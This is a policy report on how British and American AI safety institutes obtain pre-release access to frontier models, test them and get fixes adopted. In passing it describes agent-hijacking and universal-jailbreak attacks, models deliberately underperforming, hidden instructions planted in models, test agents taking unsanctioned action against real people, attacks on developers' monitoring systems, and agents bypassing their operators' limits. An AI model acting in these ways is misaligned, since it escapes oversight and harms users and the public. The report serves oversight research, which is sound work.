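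AISI has since roughly tripled its technical staff from just over 30, and some of its people come from intelligence agencies. CAISI has an office in San Francisco, close to the developers, but employs only US citizens and expects them to work mostly in person, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Recruiting from developers also carries a political risk. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director in April 2026, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, according to Transformer.

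Institutes can also borrow staff. American law allows a federal agency to take people on temporary assignment from universities and some non-profits, or from another agency that keeps paying them. The Institute for Progress considers both arrangements useful stopgaps, but insufficient even for the basic version of CAISI. The House draft would require the yearly report to Congress to cover staffing gaps and any recommendations for rotations from other agencies or organisations outside government. It would also allow exchanges with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

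### How shortage shows

An institute short of testers examines fewer models or examines them less thoroughly. NIST expects CAISI to publish four evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it. Money alone won't be enough to meet either target, because in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports, and CAISI still wasn't publishing them in November.

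On 30 September 2026, all six of CAISI's teams, including those for cyber and biological risks, listed themselves as not hiring. That was the last day of the fiscal year, and the head of NIST was running CAISI as acting director on top of his main job, so the freeze may have had causes other than a lack of money. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News also reported departures, without giving numbers or reasons.

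A small centre is also harmed more when other parts of government draw on its staff. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the administration moves three of them there, as CNA reported it planned to, CAISI could lose nearly a tenth of its staff and much of its leadership. Some people told the Associated Press that the move might still bring the centre more attention and money.

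Companies publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. This is consistent with the richer institute doing more testing. But the cards are an imperfect measure of CAISI's work, because it may have reported flaws privately, especially in a period when it could not publish.

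### Grants and free software

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gains influence by paying outside researchers. It has more than £15 million for grants, and announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project would fund 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended. If these used the whole £15 million, the average grant would be £250,000, enough to employ one or two researchers for about two years. AISI chooses which questions to fund, and a young researcher who gets a grant may build a career on one of them. Grants also help AISI find people it might later hire. They affect developers less directly, since a company will change its practices only if it finds the results useful. Some grantees would have done similar work without the funding.

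The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. A researcher uses it to specify a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring the answers. Others can then run the same test on another model and compare the results. If many researchers adopt the format, AISI can use tests written by others, and developers can run AISI's tests themselves before handing over a model. This gives the institute influence over how outsiders measure risk without having to issue a standard. Sharing the software also costs little, and a poorer institute can use it and spend its money on testers.

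### What developers' support may buy

Developers have contributed to the Alignment Project. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business joined as partners when it opened in July 2025, with Amazon offering computing credits. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million, more than a third of what AISI put in. The companies get research they may be able to use, and they benefit from the reputation of a government programme. The money goes to outside researchers, so AISI doesn't need it to pay the people who test the donors' models. But the fund would shrink if the donors left, which might make AISI a little more careful about offending them.

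Computing credits cost the donor less than their face value, and researchers can spend them only on the donor's machines. They are fairly harmless in a grant programme, but if an institute relied on them for its own tests, a developer could limit the testing of its model by letting the credits run out. An engineer seconded from a developer would bring knowledge of its models that the institute could not get with grant money, but would also learn how the institute tests them and might see a competitor's unreleased system.

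Congress is considering the EPIC Act, which would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept money from companies and philanthropists for fellowships and joint projects. The Institute for Progress supports the proposal but thinks Congress should keep paying for CAISI's core work. That division is sensible, and it would be even safer if the foundation refused money for CAISI from companies whose models CAISI tests.

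Developers can also lobby for public funding for the institutes. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. A larger public budget creates no direct obligation to OpenAI, because Congress decides the amount and can attach conditions. OpenAI might get faster and more competent testing, and might find it easier to argue that the government can manage the risks without compulsory rules.

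The request is weak evidence of a self-interested scheme, though, because groups with different interests want the same thing. In April 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent congressional appropriators a letter asking for more money for NIST and CAISI. Its co-signatories included AI safety organisations, universities, a software trade association and the business software company Workday, but no frontier developer. It would be easier to judge what a developer wants from a bigger CAISI if we knew whether it also supports giving the centre power to demand a model.

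## Negotiating access to unreleased models

Anyone can examine a model that is already on sale, but even an institute with good testers has to persuade the developer to let it test one before release. They then negotiate a voluntary access agreement, which sets how early the testers get the model, how much of it they can see and what they may tell anyone afterwards. Governments have published very few of these terms.

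### From a promise to signed agreements

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). That November, Meta, Microsoft and xAI joined those three and others in a session on testing at the Bletchley Park summit, and the UK government called the outcome a "ground-breaking plan".

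The text from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much vaguer. The participants accepted that models need testing for dangerous abilities before and after release, but no company promised to hand over a model. Governments also recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring outside testing of models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models came from the United States, so this wording arguably gave the US government, rather than the UK government, the main responsibility for them.

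A week later, ministers gave Parliament a stronger version, welcoming commitments from companies to work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The companies may well have said this in private, but nobody published a commitment that named a model or a date.

By spring 2024, only London-based Google DeepMind had given AISI access to models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, citing Politico. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public. It is hard to judge whether these companies broke a promise, because the only public text was so loosely worded.

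The US institute signed the first agreements that named particular companies. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to "major new models" before and after release. It also planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

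Within four months, the two institutes had published two joint reports. The first, in November 2024, covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested for biological, cyber and software abilities, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* The second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists both evaluations as pre-deployment tests. The British institute therefore got at least some of the access it had lacked in the spring, partly by working with the American one.

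On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the priorities of the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, which was at Bletchley, does not appear in either of NIST's announcements.

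CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since August 2024, a lot for a centre with thirty-odd staff. But the total may include tests run after release, and NIST did not break it down by model or company. AISI's count of 30 models in its first two years is not comparable, because testers can evaluate one model several times.

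### What each side gains

The government learns early what new models can do. NIST also expects officials to find out from the American agreements how the international competition in AI stands. This has little to do with safety, but it probably helps the centre keep its political support.

Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and AISI at the same time, mainly because, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), testing for national security risks needs expertise that only the institutes and the agencies around them have. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, gives the same reason for valuing the institutes, and warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. A developer that shares this worry has some reason to strengthen its relationship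 with one or two capable institutes.

Microsoft also hopes that outside testing will build public confidence in its products, and it gets to help design the tests. It will develop datasets and procedures with CAISI for probing how models fail or can be misused, and will study with AISI how well safeguards work and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's knowledge of its systems should make the tests better, but the company will also be helping to write the methods by which governments judge it. Many of the evaluators who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute for *Safety first?* had a similar complaint, that current evaluation practices suited companies better than the public or regulators.

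Developers' motives for granting access are partly commercial. The British government's memoranda with developers cover both AISI's work and much larger plans to use the companies' products in public services. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* speculates that OpenAI may hope to make governments dependent on its tools and therefore friendlier when they make policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute during a growing push for AI laws, including a controversial bill in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). The timing fits the idea that companies cooperate to make legislation less likely, but timing alone can't establish it.

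Signing a non-binding memorandum commits a company to little, because it can still decide, model by model, what to share and when. Providing access demands more, since the company has to risk a leak, assign engineers to help the testers and perhaps delay a release. The number of models that testers have received is therefore a better measure of access than the number of companies that have signed.

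### Choosing the legal form

At Bletchley, the companies and governments settled for an informal understanding. A memorandum of understanding is firmer because the parties sign a written statement of their intentions, but usually neither can enforce it. A research contract can bind both sides, which is most useful for confidentiality and ownership of results.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the strongest access term in any of the public texts. Google DeepMind will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties did not define "priority" or "technical". The memorandum is voluntary and runs for 36 months, to about December 2028. Google also offers to explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments, and the parties add that signing will neither help nor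 harm Google's bids for public contracts. That clause protects formal tenders, but it can't do much about any goodwill the agreement creates between Google and the government.

The other British texts are weaker on access, because neither commits the company to providing a model. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company continues its research with AISI into capabilities and security risks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information. Anthropic's 2026 memorandum with the Australian Government is similar. It provides for technical exchanges with Australia's new institute and has no legal effect.

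| Agreement | Is the text public? | Promise about models | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | No, only an announcement | Access to "major new models" before and after release | Not disclosed |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | None, only continued research with AISI | Not stated |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes | None, only possible sharing of technical information | Not stated |
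| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes | "Priority technical access" for AISI | 36 months |
| Australia with Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes | None, only technical exchanges | Not stated |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | No, only an announcement | Testing before and after release | Not disclosed |

The American agreements appear to promise more than most of the British ones, but outsiders can't check the wording. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the first two agreements as not legally binding. NIST has not disclosed how many days of access the testers get, who may publish the results or how either side can leave.

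AISI also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it provides for shared data, joint publications and initial projects on AI's economic effects and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In the company's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) likewise describe it as an agreement on "foundational" research. AISI had already been testing the company's models, so the terms for testing are presumably in another document.

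Binding contracts may well exist alongside the public texts. All three British memoranda allow for binding agreements, and a developer would probably want an enforceable promise of secrecy before handing over an unreleased model. If such contracts exist, the memorandum is the part written for the public, and the contract contains most of the terms that matter to a tester.

### Which models, and how early

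The 2024 American agreements covered "major new models". If the developer decides which models are major, it can treat a substantial change as a minor update. An institute could ask for a threshold that doesn't depend on the developer's judgement, such as a set increase in computing power or in scores on agreed benchmarks.

Tying access to release is also awkward because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. CAISI has tested models that "remain unreleased", which suggests that its access extends somewhat beyond models about to launch, but those models may just have been awaiting release in May 2026.

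Evaluators often have very little time with an unreleased model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and the 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order is about as long.

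To see what extra time allows, suppose testers have one working week in one case and four in the other. The main task of known length is attacking the safeguards. AISI's red team took about six hours, most of a working day, to carry out a single successful attack on those of OpenAI's chatbot. The division of the other days below is illustrative.

| Task | Five working days | Twenty working days |
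|---|---|---|
| Set up access and run existing tests | Days 1 and 2 | Days 1 to 4 |
| Attack the safeguards | Day 3 | Days 5 to 8 |
| Design new tests and repeat failed ones | No time | Days 9 to 15 |
| Report to the developer | Day 4 | Day 16 |
| Developer tries a fix and testers check it | Day 5 | Days 17 to 20 |

With a week of access, testers can run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. If the model behaves oddly on the second day, they have no time to build a test for it. If a test fails because someone set up the tools wrongly, they may have to report a low score they don't trust. Charnock and colleagues think even three weeks is usually too short for new methods and repeat runs. The developer also has only a day to fix whatever the testers find, so it may have to choose between shipping a known flaw and delaying the launch.

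During a four-week testing period, the developer has to keep staff available and may lose ground to a competitor. It is also still changing the model, so the testers may spend the month on a version that never reaches customers. The developer could instead hand over an early version for the slow tests and the final version in the last week for the quick ones. Charnock and colleagues list such interim versions, known as checkpoints, among the possible forms of access. An institute with few staff may benefit more from an early version than from a longer period with the final one, because the early version lets its testers prepare.

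### How deep the access goes

An outside tester can use a model as a customer would, use it with some of its safeguards off, or look at its inner workings. The type of access matters most when a test finds nothing, because limited access may have kept the tester from finding a problem.

A tester with ordinary access might ask a model how to make a nerve agent. If the model gives working instructions, the tester has shown that a customer could get them too. If it refuses, the tester has learned something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model could give the instructions without them, because it may refuse in the same way whether or not it has that ability. Someone could then expose the ability after release by finding a better jailbreak.

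Testing the model with reduced safeguards largely solves that problem. The developer can provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and can turn off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. If this version also fails to give useful instructions after serious attempts, the model probably lacks the ability. If it succeeds where the ordinary version refuses, the safeguards are the only thing stopping a malicious user, and the institute knows to concentrate on breaking them. Testers can also learn from the model's unedited written reasoning, which may show that the model is deliberately underperforming. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. No public British document includes a promise of the same access for AISI.

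*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that governments should require this kind of access, under strict security and confidentiality. The case for it is strong, because an institute without it can easily mistake a model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge.

Charnock and colleagues classify both ordinary use and use with reduced safeguards as "black-box" access, because the tester sees only what the model produces. Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A chatbot with millions of users might produce it every day.

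Access to the model's inner workings helps here. A language model builds its answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. A tester who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear, although the same harmful content could be worded in many ways. The tester may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. If a little training brings out a dangerous ability, the model probably had most of it already. This matters especially when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

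Charnock and colleagues call this kind of partial access "grey-box". With full, or "white-box", access, a tester can also read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers have used such methods to find dangerous abilities that they had missed when they only asked the model questions, and to look for internal signs of dishonesty. White-box testing gives the most reliable results, but even it can't prove that an ability is absent.

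Testers also need information about the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argues that it is very hard to assess unforeseen abilities without knowing what is in the training data. The developer's own test results also help, because a large gap between them and the institute's results suggests that one side has made a mistake. A company can confirm that the results agree without sharing all of its own. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones, though METR had to take the company's word for this.

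An institute that can't get every kind of access it wants should probably prioritize using the model with reduced safeguards. This lets the institute test whether the model has the dangerous ability at all, which is what governments most need to know, without requiring the developer to reveal how the model works.

### Keeping the model secure

Developers have good reasons to limit access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this case. The study, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

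Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access adds to particular security risks. Permission to change the model's inner workings is the most dangerous overall, because a hostile tester could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden instruction. Permission to read those inner workings carries a high risk of theft, because anyone who copies the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has the model. Ordinary queries are among the safest kinds of access, but a competitor who collected enough answers could still use them to train a copy.

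Some risks depend little on the depth of access. Someone may steal a tester's password, or an account may stay open after the tests end. The test results are also sensitive, because a report on how to break a model's safeguards would be useful to a criminal. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing such material as high.

These ratings are expert judgements, and the study describes some of the threats as hypothetical. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government bodies. A government institute can use security clearances and classified networks that a small non-profit lacks, but holding several developers' unreleased models also makes it an attractive target for foreign spies. Google supported the research and has an obvious interest in the subject, though the study recommends better controls rather than a general restriction of access.

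Many of the controls are ordinary contract terms. The developer can give testers accounts that expire automatically, keep the weights on its own computers and log what the testers do. The testers can agree to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. Hurel and colleagues also suggest requiring testers to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. A government institute should make sure that this clause allows it to inform its own ministers at the same time.

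The institute also doesn't want the developer to read questions that draw on intelligence about weapons. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a trial with AISI and Anthropic to protect both the questions and the model's weights. They put an Anthropic model and AISI's biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side could inspect. Anthropic could see the program that fed in the questions but not the questions themselves, and AISI never received the weights. Once the setup was complete, the evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

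That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the method is ready for routine use with the largest models. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate. The enclave also works better for a fixed list of questions than for an attack in which testers keep changing their approach. The 2026 American agreements allow testing in classified environments, which also keeps the government's questions secret, but NIST has not explained how that arrangement protects the developer's weights.

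### Who may know, and who may publish

A confidentiality clause has to cover more than computer files, because an unreleased model's existence and release date may also be commercial secrets. Even after release, testers may have good reason to withhold details. When a New York Times reporter watched AISI's testers get a recipe for a lethal mixture from an AI system, the newspaper agreed not to name the system, according to the version of the story in The Star.

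The developer will also want to know which officials see the results. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work closely with AISI on its feedback to the companies. By 2026, evaluators from across the American government could take part in CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts. They bring knowledge that CAISI lacks, but a company may be less open if the findings can reach officials who might restrict its products, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. NIST has not disclosed whether the agreements limit how other agencies can use what they learn.

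None of the public memoranda settles who may publish a test result. The research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, but a joint paper on a shared research question is different from a report that the developer's new model is unsafe. If the developer has to approve every report, readers will mostly see the flattering ones, but if the institute can publish whatever it likes, the developer may refuse to share its next model.

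A reasonable compromise would give the developer a short, fixed period to correct errors in the report and remove trade secrets or dangerous details, but no power to block publication. The institute could also reserve the right to state that it tested a model, for how long and with what access. These facts reveal almost nothing that would help a competitor, and without them a reader can't tell a thorough test from a hurried one. The joint reports of 2024 show that developers will accept some publication, although they came out when relations were new and less was at stake.

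Even if a developer agrees to let an institute publish, the institute's own government may stop it. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing in June 2026, and no agreement with a company could have prevented that.

### If the developer stops cooperating

A developer can reduce its cooperation without formally ending it. It can deliver the model three days before release instead of seven, or leave the safeguards on, and blame the schedule. Outsiders would see no change, and the developer could still truthfully mention government testing in its publicity. An institute can protect itself a little by agreeing on a minimum period and depth of access, and by recording the access it receives each time.

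The published memoranda impose no penalty on a developer that refuses access altogether, or that withholds models because its own government asked it to, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026. A better agreement would at least require notice and let testers finish work in progress and keep their results.

The institute could still test the model after release, but Charnock and colleagues write that safeguards would hide some of the model's abilities and that limits on the number of requests might leave the testers with too little data for reliable conclusions. In the EU, by contrast, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the authorities evaluate a general-purpose model through its programming interface and, when necessary, its source code.

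An institute without enforcement powers can still make a refusal public. The 2024 report that three companies had not shared their models embarrassed them, and two of the three signed with the American institute within months. The California bill may have mattered more than the embarrassment, and Meta, the third company, did not sign. Publicity probably works best on a developer that already advertises its concern for safety. The institute also has to decide that it can risk annoying the company, which is easier when several others are still sharing their models.

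## Giving developers a reason to act on the findings

A developer can ignore an institute's findings and release the model anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless fixed faults that AISI and CAISI reported. The main reason is probably that a company doesn't want criminals to use its product to build a weapon or rob its customers, and would rather hear about a weakness from a government tester than from the victim of an attack.

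### From a private report to a repair

The procedure comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product usually tells the manufacturer privately, gives it a set period, often 90 days, to fix the flaw, and then publishes. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2025 post in which the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, explored how far such methods suit AI safeguards.

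The fit is imperfect, because a jailbreak is harder to repair than most software bugs. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines of code and change them, but a jailbreak exploits something that a model or a filter learned from examples, and a repair that blocks one wording may leave similar ones working. Testers can help again by attacking the repaired version, which shows whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported example.

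Early reports take less work to act on, because the engineers are still working on the safeguards and no customer depends on them yet. AISI lost that advantage in September 2026, when Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Private reporting keeps a working attack away from criminals and spares the company some embarrassment, which makes it more likely to share its next model. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many faults the testers found or how long the developer left them open.

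### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in September 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025, provide the best public evidence. The table shows what each company let the testers do.

| | OpenAI with CAISI | OpenAI with AISI | Anthropic with both institutes |
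|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers, a system that spots and blocks jailbreaks |
| Period | July 2025 | From May 2025, through the launches in July and August | The year to September 2025, before and after launches |
| Access | Early access to the product, then the released version | Prototype safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies, the written reasoning of the monitoring models | Prototype filters, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, design documents, known weaknesses, live filter scores |
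| Contact | Not disclosed | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact in critical phases |

CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and to pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

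The working attack probably mattered a good deal. Suppose a repair costs a company *R*, the probability that someone will exploit the fault is *p*, and an exploit would do the company *H* in damage. A self-interested company makes the repair when *R* < *p* × *H*. While the two flaws seemed unexploitable, *p* was close to zero, and a busy engineering team could reasonably have left them for later. An attack that succeeds half the time makes *p* much larger. *H* was substantial because customers were already using the product, and *R* was at most a day's delay for some engineers, so almost any company would have made the repair.

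AISI's work with OpenAI was slower, with repeated rounds in which AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. OpenAI also built special configurations for the testers in response to their findings. Over the summer AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to correct how it enforced its usage policies or to train its filters further. However, OpenAI writes only that it "triaged" the reports, or sorted them by urgency, so it may not have fixed everything.

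By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers, which made the testing more efficient but also means that some of the faults they reported were much less dangerous in practice than they would look in a list.

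Government testers found several kinds of weakness in successive versions of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of weaknesses, so it redesigned the structure of its safeguards. When it published its account, it was still using another universal jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve its defences. The testers also pressed Anthropic on what evidence it needed to support its view of the threats and on how it monitors models after launch. The effects of this advice are hard to measure, but they may last longer than those of a patch.

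Both companies chose what to disclose, and both had reason to choose successes. The public record depends almost entirely on their accounts, because the institutes added little. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies for the rest. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did much the same, citing the companies' posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements". The companies' accounts are still specific enough to have some value as evidence, and the institutes could have objected to a false claim about their own work.

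Public credit helps both developers and institutes. Anthropic names AISI and CAISI as outside testers on its page about voluntary commitments, so customers can see that government experts have examined its models. The institutes can cite this credit when they ask ministers and legislators for money. It matters more for CAISI while it cannot publish its own evaluation reports. But a developer can also withhold credit, and an institute that needs it may hesitate to press an unwelcome finding.

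AISI has also published results that cover several developers. In one comparison between model generations, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from DSIT, the science department that AISI was then part of. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. AISI deserves some of the credit for the improvement, but probably not most of it, since developers also ran large testing programmes of their own. OpenAI alone reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards.

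### Testing software and methods that others adopt

An institute can also change what developers do by making a good method easy to copy. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its testing software, in spring 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. It has since published a toolkit for isolating AI agents during tests, and Transect, which helps testers follow what an agent did. In June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook describing the rest of its testing platform. Other organisations can use single components or model their own platform on the whole design, which AISI calls "building their own AISI".

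Shared software can also shorten disputes about results, because developers can run AISI's tests themselves. A developer that doubts a finding can repeat the test and read the record of what the model did. Its engineers can also rerun the test to check their fix.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for a larger role for AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for developers too if the government keeps supporting it.

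Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that AISI help set the requirements for private firms that test AI systems for critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. AISI would influence the market through government purchasing without certifying any model as safe, a role its founders ruled out. However, it would need a wider mandate, and its staff would have less time for frontier models.

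Two organisations can use the same software and still disagree. AISI found in 2026 that the measured ability of AI agents changes when testers let them use more computing power. A developer that runs an Inspect test with less computing power than AISI may honestly report a weaker model. The software also doesn't define how dangerous is too dangerous, so a developer could adopt every tool AISI publishes and keep its own threshold for release.

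Safety cases bear more directly on that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI announced work on them in August 2024 and that November published a template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included safety cases among the new processes it described.

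AISI may have contributed to this, but the aviation and nuclear industries had used safety cases for decades. OpenAI also had a more pressing reason to tighten its procedures, because in July 2026 its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Best practice that nobody has to follow

The British government has tried to influence developers through voluntary guidance since before AISI existed. Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, it encouraged companies to publish their safety policies and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* as a reference for what those policies might contain.

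The AI Security Institute (AISI) returned to this approach on 12 October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. Three weeks earlier, at the United Nations, the prime minister had committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

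It argues that AI abilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. AISI had learned this partly from its own experience, when agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Voluntary testing concentrates on the weeks before launch, so it can miss risks that appear earlier. AISI has begun to examine more of what happens inside the companies, and in July 2026 it described early results from attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own models.

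The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", but that best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". AISI has no power to mandate anything, so it gives up nothing by making the first statement, which makes the discussion less threatening to developers. The possibility of formal standards gives them a reason to take part. A company that already follows a strict practice may want its competitors to have to follow it too, while a company with looser practices may want to keep the eventual standard weak. AISI needs both kinds of company to take part, but it can't simply write down whatever they all agree on, because that would probably be what they already do.

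Four days later CAISI issued a narrower document with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent bypasses its operator's limits without being told to. They include protecting monitoring systems from failure, keeping evidence, checking that containment works before the agent resumes, and notifying the government.

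According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document draws partly on CAISI's experience testing frontier models, and members of a NIST-run consortium commented on it. The ban on CAISI's evaluation reports evidently does not extend to guidance. Guidance criticises no particular company, so it is politically easier to publish but puts little pressure on any of them.

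Voluntary practices can become expected or required over time. A large customer may write them into a contract, or a court may decide that a careful company would have followed them. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which the ten practices build on, was voluntary when NIST published it in 2014, but three years later the president ordered federal agencies to use it.

Australia may go further by making safety protections compulsory for frontier developers operating there. Its government announced the plans on 10 November 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the protections with penalties, and the Australian institute would supply technical expertise. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation and respond to updated standards. The government has not yet published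 a draft law. If one passes, practices that institutes worked out voluntarily with developers could become legal duties for American companies in Australia.

### How institutes can feed the standards bodies

Formal standards mostly come from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization. National standards bodies propose a standard, expert committees draft it and the members vote on it. The whole process usually takes about three years. An AI safety institute has no vote, but it can send staff to the committees, supply test methods it has already tried on real models, and brief its country's delegation.

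*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes are well suited to this role. They have technical experts and a mandate to work internationally, and as government bodies they can bring a country's companies and researchers together. The paper compares three possible groupings. The first is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI that ten countries and the European Union signed in May 2024. The second adds China to a group led by the United States, and the third is open to all countries.

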